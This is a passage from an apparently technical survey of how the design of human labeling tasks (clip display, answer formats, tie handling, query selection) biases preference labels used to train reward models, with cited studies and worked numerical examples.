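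Careful workers would make this mistake too. Suppose someone knows nothing about the set in advance and has seen $t$ circles, of which the latest ranks $r$-th from the bottom. The best estimate of its position in the whole set, as a fraction from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{r}{t+1}$$

The first circle gets $1/2$, because it could rank anywhere. The last is the second smallest of five and gets $2/6$, a lower score than the first circle, which is smaller. Wang and Pananjady prove that this rule minimizes the expected squared error if every order is equally likely. They also prove that with four or more items, any rule whose scores rise with an item's rank among those seen so far will, for some order, give a lower-ranked item a higher score than a higher-ranked one.

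In another experiment, workers gave five large circles an average score of 8.99 out of 10 if they had just seen five small ones, but 6.78 if they had just seen the same large ones. Much of this gap follows from the instructions, since the second group saw only large circles, some of which belonged in the lower bands. But the correct average for the first group was 8, so those workers overrated the large circles by a full band.

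Contrast distorts comparisons less than it distorts ratings. If a terrible clip makes the next two clips each look one point better, the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons resist contrast best when both clips are on the screen together. When they play one after the other, the first clip changes how the second looks, and the labeler has to compare the second with a memory of the first.

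Showing the clips side by side also has drawbacks. Nobody can watch two videos closely at once, so the labeler needs to be able to replay them. A small difference can also seem more important when people see two options together than when they judge each one alone, which psychologists call distinction bias. None of the experiments in this section compared the two displays directly, so the case for side-by-side clips rests on arguments about memory and contrast.

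People comparing texts can look back and forth between them, but they may not bother. *Style Over Substance* (2023) showed crowd workers two answers side by side and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. A delay removes the incentive to click quickly, but it doesn't ensure that people read the answers.

### Anchoring on a first example

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowd workers rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a stated value of 100.

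With both questions on one screen, seeing the reference raised the average rating by about 14 points (72.94 for workers who saw it, 58.92 for those who didn't). With one question per screen, it raised the average by about 8 points (69.02 versus 61.25).

The reference usually made workers more consistent with one another. On separate screens, for example, a measure of consistency for coherence ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Some of this may be a real improvement, because workers without a reference have to guess what a score of 60 means. But a reference can also lead workers to the same wrong score, and the study had no correct scores to check the ratings against.

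The first clip in a labeling session can set the standard by which labelers judge later clips. A practice round that covers the full range from bad to good should reduce this effect, since labelers then know the scale before their answers count.

### Position on the screen

Some labelers may favor the left-hand option, or whichever they read first. Koo and colleagues tested this by having people compare pairs of answers in both orders. People chose the more favored position both times in 20% of pairs, while random choices would give about 25%.

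Ordinary mistakes can produce this figure even without a position preference. Suppose a labeler has no preference for either side, picks the better answer 72% of the time, and sees each pair in both orders. This labeler will pick the first position both times if they choose correctly when the better answer is first and incorrectly when it is second, which happens in $0.72 \times 0.28 \approx 20\%$ of pairs. A real preference would make the labeler pick one position both times more often than the other, but the main comparison includes only the larger of those two figures.

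In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students who compared projects they had scored equally also didn't clearly favor the ones they had seen first or last.

AI judges can be much more sensitive to position than people. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reordering the answers lowered one judge's benchmark score from 75.8 to 29.6. The effect was much smaller in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where AI judges ranked five answers. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, and would have been 20% if position made no difference. A team that tests its labeling screen on AI judges therefore can't assume that people will show the same effect.

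### Splitting judgments over several screens

Designers often ask several questions about the same behavior. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, gave each output an overall score and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how the arrangement of such questions affects the labels and the models trained on them. It studied hate speech and offensive language in tweets, not reward learning, and people judged single tweets instead of comparing behaviors.

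The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and then labeled up to 50 tweets. In every version, three people labeled each of the 3,000 tweets.

| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
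| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People applied the fewest labels of both kinds when the questions shared a single screen. Moving the questions to two screens raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by about 7 percentage points. When people went through all the tweets twice, they labeled 59.0% offensive if the question about offensiveness came first and 54.4% if it came second.

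Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. They tested every model on labels from all five versions combined. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), at 77.2%, compared with 79.2–80.2% for the others. For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Models did not do better on test labels from the version they had been trained on.

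For hate speech, majority labels from different versions agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48–0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The predictions of models trained on those labels agreed more closely, at 0.75–0.84. Much of the disagreement between labels was probably random, since each majority came from just three people, and training averaged it out.

For offensive language, the four models trained on the other versions agreed with one another at 0.86–0.90, but the single-screen model agreed with them at 0.68–0.75. The labels it was trained on differed from the others in a consistent direction, and the model learned that difference.

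It is unclear why the single screen had this effect. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or picked the hate speech button more often because it came first. Distinction bias could also have led them to think too hard about which of the two labels fitted. In the versions with two passes, people may have been tired during the second pass. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a version with the buttons reversed to measure the effect of button order.

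A designer can expect the arrangement to affect the labels, but the direction of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the same two questions in which the single screen produced more offensive-language labels (40.0%) than two screens did (33.8–35.4%).

### What random order fixes

If annotators consistently prefer one side, randomizing positions keeps that preference from favoring one system. In human evaluations for *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), the software randomly assigned each model's answer to option A or option B.

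Suppose labelers favor the answer on the left as if its reward were 1 point higher. If the new model's answer is always on the left, 73% of labelers will choose it over an equally good answer from the old model. If each model's answer is on the left half the time, labelers will choose each one 50% of the time, as they should.

Randomizing the order removes the overall bias toward the left-hand answer, but when one answer really is better, it leaves noise that makes the preference look weaker. Suppose 80% of labelers would prefer the better answer if position had no effect. With the same left-hand advantage, 92% choose it when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The average is 76%, so the reward model fits a reward gap of 1.13 instead of 1.39.

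The order of queries also needs shuffling, so that clips from one system don't always follow bad ones. This balances contrast effects over many clips, but a clip shown only once keeps any advantage or disadvantage from its position. Kern and colleagues similarly suggest collecting labels with several versions of the task, so that the labels don't all depend on the quirks of one layout.

Shuffling the texts doesn't reduce overload. If labelers skim the last three texts in every list of nine, random order spreads the skimming evenly over the answers, but people still read a third of the material badly. Shuffling also doesn't help if labelers skip the end of every text, as people tended to do in the blurred-text experiment. Showing fewer or shorter texts per query would help more.

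## Choosing the form of the answer

After labelers watch the clips or read the texts, they have to give their judgment in the form the task allows. Each form requires them to do something different and leads to its own kind of error.

| Form of answer | What the labeler has to do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Place one behavior on a remembered scale | The scale drifts, or differs between people |
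| Choice | Decide which behavior is better | A guess when neither seems better |
| Choice with "tie" and "can't tell" | Also decide whether the difference matters and whether the evidence is sufficient | Using the extra buttons to avoid hard pairs |
| Strength of preference | Also judge the size of the difference | "Much better" means different things to different people |
| Separate criteria | Judge speed, safety and so on one at a time | One strong impression affects every criterion |
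| Continuous signal | Watch, judge and react all at once | The reaction lands on a later moment |

### Scores and comparisons

A fair test of scores against comparisons needs the same people to judge the same things both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The same expert also compared 612 pairs of those paintings on each quality, with ties allowed.

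The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different category. All five experts in a group agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on 28.7% when the researchers converted their scores into choices.

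Comparing took 108 hours in total and scoring took 7, mainly because the task required 12 times as many comparisons as scores. Comparisons still produced better agreement than scores when the researchers used equal numbers of each. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for coloration, so comparisons seem to help most when the criterion is vague.

More points on a scale don't guarantee finer distinctions. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask research questions, more than 85% of ratings on a five-point scale were 1 or 5, so the scale worked almost like a yes-or-no question.

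Comparisons can't show whether either behavior is good. If two delivery robots both crash, the labeler can only pick the milder crash. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, therefore use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to separate good items from bad ones, then comparisons to rank the good ones. They tested this only in simulation, and their goal was to find the best few items, whereas a reward model also has to recognize bad behavior. Zhao and colleagues rank the paintings using comparisons and set the scale using the few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

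### How often scores and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores with direct choices on 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Thirteen workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers pooled three people's judgments in each form, then checked whether people chose the answer with the higher score. The scores and choices disagreed on 59% of pairs.

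Most disagreements between scores and choices involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two forms gave opposite winners in only 14%. Scores often tied because about 80% of the answers received a 5, 6 or 7.

Some of the disagreement also comes from having different people give the scores and the choices, rather than from the form. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one worker's choices and the pooled choices of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, scores and choices agree 63% of the time. That comparison pooled three people on both sides, which should raise agreement somewhat, so the form may still have an effect, but much of the 59% disagreement probably reflects differences between people. People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026),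 ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues' explanation is that people pay attention to different qualities when scoring answers than when comparing them, especially when two answers are about equally good. In one of their examples, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. But the paper's summary describes the opposite pattern, in which dense answers get higher scores and accuracy decides the comparisons, so it is unclear which qualities each form favors.

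The researchers also had people score two answers shown together. These scores disagreed with the scores for answers shown singly on 58% of pairs. Seeing the answers side by side may matter as much as whether the labeler gives a score or picks a winner. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI judges exaggerate small differences in tone and style when they compare answers.

Later work hasn't settled how much the form itself contributes. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts use both forms, which is the right design, but their tests measured how well experts agreed with one another.

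The form of feedback can also change which trained system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's choices and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a reference chatbot's answers, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the model trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the model trained on scores gained 5.0. A team that uses the same form of feedback for training and testing may overestimate its progress.

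### Ties and "can't tell"

If the screen has no tie button, labelers who see no difference have to guess. If it has one, the developer has to decide what to do with the ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, recommend a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that includes them. With $\Delta$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B,

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}} \qquad P(\text{B preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{\Delta}}$$

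and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The number $\theta$ sets how readily people call ties. At $\theta = 1$ they never do, and the formula is the ordinary one.

Suppose 100 labelers judge each of two pairs, and $\theta$ is 2. The table shows the reward gap that best fits each pair on its own.

| Treatment of ties | 50 prefer A, 20 prefer B, 30 ties | 10 prefer A, 4 prefer B, 86 ties |
|---|---|---|
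| Use the formula with ties | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Drop the ties | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Force a choice, and undecided labelers guess at random | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Force a choice, and undecided labelers all pick B | 0.00 | −2.20 |

(At $\theta = 2$ the formula never predicts more than a third ties, so it fits the second pair only roughly.)

Dropping the ties makes the gap look equally large in both pairs, although 86 of 100 people saw no difference in the second. The second pair has less influence on training because it has only 14 labels left, compared with 70 for the first, but those labels still train the model to predict too large a gap.

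Random guesses do less harm. Liu and colleagues prove that random guessing shrinks the gap by at most $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 when $\theta$ is 2 and 0.96 when it is 5. But tired labelers may not guess at random. If B is the longer answer and everyone undecided picks it for that reason, the reward model learns from the second pair a strong preference for length that hardly anyone has.

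A tie button prevents this. The developer can then count each tie as half a vote for each side, which gives the same reward gaps as having labelers guess at random, or use the formula with ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses that formula, with $\theta = 5$, in a reward model for generated video, because the ordinary formula often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. Liu and colleagues also got better chatbots with the formula with ties, but AI models supplied the ties in their experiments.

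"Can't tell" needs different treatment from a tie. Suppose the 30 undecided labelers in the first pair couldn't see how the attempts ended, and this was unrelated to which one they would have preferred. Leaving them out gives the right gap, 0.92, while counting them as ties shrinks it to 0.62. If one button covers both cases, the developer can't know which treatment is correct.

Raters can also use extra buttons to avoid hard choices. Individual painting experts called ties in 0% to 25.7% of pairs, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. The instructions should specify how small a difference has to be to count as a tie.

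### Strength of preference

Suppose two robots make the same delivery, one in 60 seconds and the other in 61. Nearly everyone will prefer the faster one, just as nearly everyone will prefer a robot that delivers safely to one that hits a pedestrian. If 95% of labelers agree in both cases, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both pairs a reward gap of about 3, because it calculates the gap from how much labelers disagree.

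Asking people how much better one option is can separate these cases. They usually answer with buttons such as "slightly better" and "much better". *ResponseRank* (2025) describes other methods, including a slider and a task where people sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then say how far apart the tiers are.

Strong preferences seem more reliable. In the three-day retest, people stood by 73.9% of their "much better" answers and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, although with only 75 comparisons this difference could be due to chance. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same tendency in HelpSteer3, a large public dataset of chatbot comparisons. They set aside one labeler's answer at a time and compared it with the other labelers' answers when those all favored the same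 response. It matched a weak preference 96.35% of the time and a strong one 100% of the time.

These results support using strength labels, but they don't show that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better". Khorasani and colleagues treat the steps as equal. Their method trains toward a larger reward gap when the stated preference is stronger, and an AI judge preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained with ordinary DPO in 65–68% of cases. The method also corrects for response length and for differences between prompts, so strength labels account for only part of the improvement.

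Some teams keep only the strong preferences because they are less noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models on these alone, which make up 291 of the 673 pairs with a preferred answer. Filtering training data this way has the same drawback as dropping ties, because it removes the labels that show when a difference is small.

### Separate judgments on several criteria

An overall choice requires the labeler to weigh every criterion at once. Suppose one robot serves toast with its gripper instead of a spatula, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Labelers who disagree about which is worse give opposite answers, and the reward model gets no information about why. Labelers can also focus on one conspicuous criterion, such as speed, and choose the faster robot no matter how careless it was.

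In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), labelers watched two complete attempts side by side, wrote their own criteria for what mattered, and picked the better attempt on each. In the toast task, 295 pairs produced more than 1,477 judgments on 41 differently worded criteria. The reward model takes a criterion as text, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as related, and scores the attempt on that criterion alone. The researchers then used five criteria to train the robot. In the other three real-world tasks, they fixed the criteria in advance.

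Labelers watched each pair of videos once and then answered about five questions, so each judgment took about half as long as a single overall choice (a speedup of 1.85). Labeling a pair this way still takes roughly $5/1.85 \approx 2.7$ times as long as asking one overall question.

The five judgments a labeler makes about a pair aren't independent. A labeler who looks away when the toast falls may get several criteria wrong, and one who notices the fall may also mark down the robot's smoothness out of annoyance. If errors within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, five labels are worth only about 1.7 independent ones for estimating something they all measure. The developer still learns more from them than from 1.7 answers to the same question, since each concerns a different quality, but a team shouldn't report 1,477 judgments as though it had shown people 1,477 pairs.

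Across the four real-world tasks, the method beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average. Greater labeling effort doesn't explain this, because Torne and colleagues collected about as many overall choices in three of the tasks and took more time to label overall choices in the fourth. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, the advantage over an equal number of overall choices was small (84% success compared with 79%). A version that averaged the criteria into a single reward succeeded only 18% of the time. That version also used a different training algorithm, but the result suggests that separate labels may help little if training merges them again.

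Labelers can name only the problems they notice, so if nobody thinks of damage to the table, the robot gets no feedback on it. A designer could list the essential criteria and add a blank field for others. Each criterion also needs its own rule for handling ties. Torne and colleagues drop them.

### Continuous feedback while watching

In some systems, a person watches the agent learn and reacts in real time. These reactions typically arrive 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Suppose a robot that takes ten steps a second drops a cup and immediately reaches down to pick it up. The labeler's disapproval arrives two to eight steps after the drop, so it counts against the reaching instead.

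The 2017 method credits each reaction to events a fixed number of steps earlier and spreads some of the credit further back. But the delay varies with the person's attention and the complexity of the scene, so *DQN-TAMER* (2018) assumes a range of likely delays. In its experiments, human feedback could make learning worse if the algorithm treated it as immediate, and allowing for delay helped even when the assumed range was wrong. The agent can also pause at every step to wait for an answer, as *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, though this is slower than live feedback.

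Live scores also drift. The survey notes that people give less positive feedback over time. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined scores from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games, for 5 or 10 minutes each. Nearly identical moments received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen think people's expectations change, so wandering around a maze looks promising at first and aimless later. Their evidence is plots and examples, and lapses of attention or late reactions could explain some of the differences.

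Their method converts the scores into comparisons between moments close together in time. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. The moment with the higher score is preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair is a tie and counts half for each moment. Suppose a labeler scores two moments 0.6 and 0.2 early on, then scores two very similar moments 0.1 and −0.3 eight minutes later. The raw scores conflict, but the first moment in each pair still ranks higher.

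Converting the ten scores into 45 pairs doesn't add evidence, because the pairs reuse the same scores. It doesn't remove the reaction delay either. With one score every half second, a delay of 0.8 seconds still means that a reaction is recorded one or two moments late.

Ji and Chen first used scores from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, and agents trained on the converted scores beat agents trained on the raw scores in all three games. With all 50 people, the converted scores did slightly worse in one game. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person, had all 50 models vote on each pair, and used the share of votes as the label. This did best in every game and beat a reward function handwritten by experts in two. Voting reduces the effect of one person's lapses or unusual standards, but not of errors that all 50 people share, such as late reactions.

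## Choosing comparisons that people can answer

A tie button records that a labeler couldn't choose, but by then the labeler has spent time trying. The software that picks pairs of clips can prevent some of this wasted effort. A robot in training produces far more clips than people can watch, so developers want each label to improve the reward model as much as possible. One way is to ask about pairs whose answer the model can't predict, but people often can't decide between those clips either.

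### Selection by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. They drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as they would show the labeler, had each model predict the labeler's choice, and kept the pairs for which the predictions varied most. If models trained on slightly different labels disagree about a pair, the labels collected so far probably aren't enough to tell which clip is better.

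This method tends to pick near-ties. Suppose the three models estimate the reward gap between two clips as −1, 0 and 1. The logistic formula converts these gaps into a 27%, 50% and 73% chance that the first clip wins. For another pair, the models estimate the gap as 3, 4 and 5. These estimates are just as far apart, but the chances are 95%, 98% and 99%, so the models' predictions look similar.

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximate formula to show that reward models disagree more about two clips when the clips' true rewards are closer, if the models' errors are equally large for every clip. When people compared clips of simulated robots, their answers also matched the true reward less often if the gap in reward was small. In four simulated tasks, only 24–36% of the pairs chosen for high disagreement differed enough for the paper's simulated labeler to tell the clips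 apart.

The assumption of equal errors matters. Reward models may also give conflicting scores to a clip of a cartwheel because their training data included no cartwheels, though a person might judge the clip easily.

Pairs of clips can be hard to compare for different reasons. Two walking robots may look almost identical. One robot may be faster and the other smoother, so the labeler has to decide how much speed matters relative to smoothness. Or one clip may begin with the robot standing and the other with it on the floor, so it is unclear whether to judge the robot's starting position or what it did from there. Christiano and colleagues used clips that generally began in different situations, and noted that this makes the answers harder to interpret.

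They called their selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. This can't be because the comparisons were hard for people to answer, since those tests used simulated labelers that always followed the true reward. The cause is unclear, but the method may have used labels on behavior that had little relevance to the system being trained. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a later method that draws clips from recent experience to keep the comparisons relevant to the system's current behavior.

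### How much an answer is worth

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) illustrates the problem using the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate. The user's favorite speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second. To cut the range in half, the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would be very informative if the user could tell the difference.

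A choice between 2 and 8 divides the range at the same point, since anyone whose favorite speed is below 5 is closer to 2. Their method prefers this kind of question. It scores a pair $Q$ by the information expected from the answer $q$:

$$\text{information} = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome, and $\omega$ is one of the reward functions the user might have. The first term is the software's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the software knew the user's reward function, and it is high when the user finds the choice hard.

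Suppose the favorite speed is either 3 or 7, with equal probability, and each meter per second away from it costs 1 point. Breaking a plate costs 4 points. With the usual logistic formula for the user's choices, the scores are:

| Choice | Chance of picking the first option if the favorite is 3 | Same chance if the favorite is 7 | Software's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information (bits) |
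|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 55% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 2 or 8 | 98% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Plate safe or plate broken, same speed | 98% | 98% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

One answer to the second question gives more information than 120 answers to the first. The third question is as easy as the second, but its answer gives no information because both kinds of user answer it the same way.

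Task-induced bias also distorts labels most when the two options are nearly tied. Suppose being on the left adds the equivalent of 1 point to an option. If the screen always shows 5.1 on the left, a user whose favorite speed is 3 will pick it over a nearly tied option about 69% of the time. If the choice is between 8 on the left and 2 on the right, the same user will still pick 2 about 95% of the time.

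Bıyık and colleagues compared their method with volume removal, a popular way of choosing questions at the time. Volume removal scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to remove from the possible reward functions. A coin-flip question halves the probability of every reward function, whatever the answer, so it gets the top score even though the relative probabilities of the reward functions stay the same. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips is an optimal question under volume removal. Volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually stops at some other pair first.

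They tested both methods on people. Fifteen taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 taught a real robot arm to reach for an object. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behavior trained on their information-gain answers ($p < 0.05$).

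The formula estimates difficulty from the reward gap alone, so it rates a pair as easy even if the labeler can't see the collision that makes one clip much worse. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for questions that are hard to interpret. Their penalty is smaller when one feature differs much more than any other, so a pair that differs mainly in speed gets a smaller penalty than one that differs equally in speed and clearance. The robot stops asking questions when the penalty for even the best remaining one exceeds the value of its information. They tested these penalties only with simulated users.

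### Creating clearer pairs

Selection can't help much if all the available clips look alike. Mu, Luan and colleagues therefore first train the robot to perform a variety of distinct movements, without any labels. The software then scores each pair of clips by

$$(1 + \text{difference in predicted return}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement})$$

with both quantities scaled from 0 to 1. A near-tie with the highest possible disagreement scores 2, while a pair with a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.7. This raised the share of pairs that the simulated labeler could tell apart to 29–48%. The method also learned faster with a perfect simulated labeler, so fewer labeling mistakes can't be the only reason it works.

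*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses past answers to predict which pairs of clips people can tell apart. A neural network turns each clip into a point, and training moves two points apart if labelers could choose between the clips and together if they skipped the pair. The software then favors pairs whose points are far apart. In a test with human labelers and a simulated walking robot, people gave a preference for 63% of these pairs, compared with 53% of pairs chosen by disagreement. Their preferences were right 87% of the time instead of 67%, and the trained robot's return was 421 instead of 266. The test was small, with three training runs per method and 100 labels per run.

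*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new behavior for each question instead of searching through old clips. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far and picks several that differ from one another. It plans the best behavior under each one, then shows the pair expected to yield the most information.

The software also changes the scene. If every route to a customer crosses the same amount of grass, no comparison of routes can show whether the user minds grass. The software can turn a stretch of grass into gravel in simulation, or move a laptop into the path of a robot carrying coffee. It tries different scenes and keeps the one that yields the most informative pair. Both options in a pair use the same scene, so the labeler doesn't have to account for different surroundings.

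Tung and colleagues tested CRED on 25 people, who also used two other methods in random order. One method chose the most informative pair from random movements in randomly varied scenes. The other followed the current best guess of the reward function, with some random variation. For each method, participants answered six questions about carrying an object over a table and six about a delivery route. The researchers told them to prefer avoiding electronics and asphalt roads, so the true reward was known and could be compared with the learned one. The table shows medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

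| Method | Ease of choosing (1–7) | NASA-TLX workload | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 6.0 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random movements, random scenes | 4.5 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Current best guess | 5.0 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its accuracy advantage over random movements in the table task. The random-movement method used the same information score as Bıyık and colleagues, so a good score isn't enough to make questions easy. Random routes also didn't have to reach the goal, which made them harder to interpret. Some of the difference in ease may therefore come from CRED's routes being purposeful, rather than from clearer contrasts.

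CRED needs a simulator whose scenes it can rearrange, so a team working only with recorded videos can't use it. Searching over both scenes and behaviors also takes a lot of computation. The study drew its options as arrows on a picture of the scene, which are probably easier to compare than two videos.

### What easy pairs leave out

If labelers only see obvious contrasts, the reward model may never learn finer distinctions. Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour to give pedestrians more room. Labelers easily agree that the extra room is worth a delay of 2 seconds but not 30. Finding out whether the limit is 10 seconds or 12 requires comparisons between routes that people find almost equally good.

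Whether this matters depends on the choices the robot will face. If every detour in the city takes either 3 seconds or 25, answers to the easy comparisons may be enough. But fine distinctions tend to become more important as training progresses, because a robot that has stopped making obvious mistakes has to choose among good options.

Some evidence suggests that a team can go too far in seeking clear pairs. When Mu, Hu and colleagues always picked the pairs their method rated clearest, success with a simulated labeler was 61% in a dial-turning task and 49% in a task of sweeping an object into a hole. Their usual method, which samples from a wider range of clear pairs, reached 78% and 68%. Their explanation is that the clearest pairs were probably too similar to one another. This result doesn't show that near-ties would have helped.

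Disagreement selection did surprisingly well in the same paper. It produced the smallest share of distinguishable pairs in all four tasks where the researchers measured this (13–32%, compared with 36–50% for a standard reward model), yet it led to better behavior than the standard model in every task. The simulated labeler skipped pairs that were too close to distinguish, so a near-tie wasted a question but didn't add a wrong label. Near-ties may do more harm when people feel they have to answer, because a guess can add a wrong label.

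Choosing comparisons by information gain partly solves the problem, because it stops selecting easy questions once their answers are known. But if people pick the better clip in a pair only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 independent labels for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right. Before paying for those labels, a team should check whether a longer clip or another camera angle would make the difference visible.

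*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims to minimize the number of labels on chatbot answers needed to train a good reward model. Under this goal, a label comparing two long, nearly equal answers counts the same as one comparing two short, clearly different answers. A team that pays labelers by the hour should instead measure how much it learns per hour of labeling.

Selecting which behaviors to compare can also remove the bad ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed people simulated behavior because running arbitrary movements on a real robot is unsafe. A safety filter would have left only acceptable behavior, and they cite findings that reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behavior that people reject.

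### Pointing out what labelers overlook

Sometimes two clips differ clearly in a way the labeler hasn't noticed. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans. The participants struggled to decide what mattered before they knew what the robot could do. One thought that knocking over a can was a serious failure until he saw the robot pick up a fallen can. Participants also missed small collisions and got bored.

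The researchers built a labeling screen to address these problems. It starts with pairs that show many kinds of behavior, so labelers see the range early. Buttons let labelers jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can. For each clip, a chart shows the feature furthest from its average across the dataset, such as an unusually long path. The software also repeats a pair occasionally, praises labelers who give the same answer, and suggests a break to those who don't.

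In a second study, 42 people each labeled 105 different pairs, half of them with the new screen and half with a standard one. Ten pairs were repeated to measure how consistently people labeled them.

| Measure | Standard screen | FARPLS | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| Easy to establish criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
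| Mental challenge (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |

Of the 21 people with the standard screen, 18 overlooked power use, 14 contact force and 8 the angle between the gripper and the can. None overlooked collisions. Power use and contact force aren't visible in the videos, so watching more closely wouldn't have helped people notice them. People with the standard screen were still fairly confident in their answers, so a team is unlikely to discover missing information by looking for low confidence.

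Labelers gave about one more matching answer in ten, but took 39% longer. Lyu and colleagues didn't test the parts of the screen separately, so the reminders to stay attentive may account for some of the gain. They also didn't train a reward model on the labels. A labeler who always follows the chart will be consistent even if the chart shows something unimportant.

This is a real risk because the software picks the most unusual feature, not the most important one. A robot that uses an unusual amount of power may also avoid hitting the other cans. If the chart makes labelers give too much weight to power, they will all make the same mistake. Some participants wanted to see every feature and choose which ones to display. That would reduce this shared influence, but people could overlook features again.

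Merker and colleagues tested a more direct prompt. Before the comparisons, the robot named a feature it was unsure about, such as its distance from a person, and asked the labeler to focus on it. Twelve people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee, with and without these prompts and with two ways of choosing questions. The prompts made the rewards more accurate ($p < 0.001$), the choices easier and the workload lower ($p = 0.002$ for both). Choosing questions about the neglected feature also improved accuracy but had no effect on workload.

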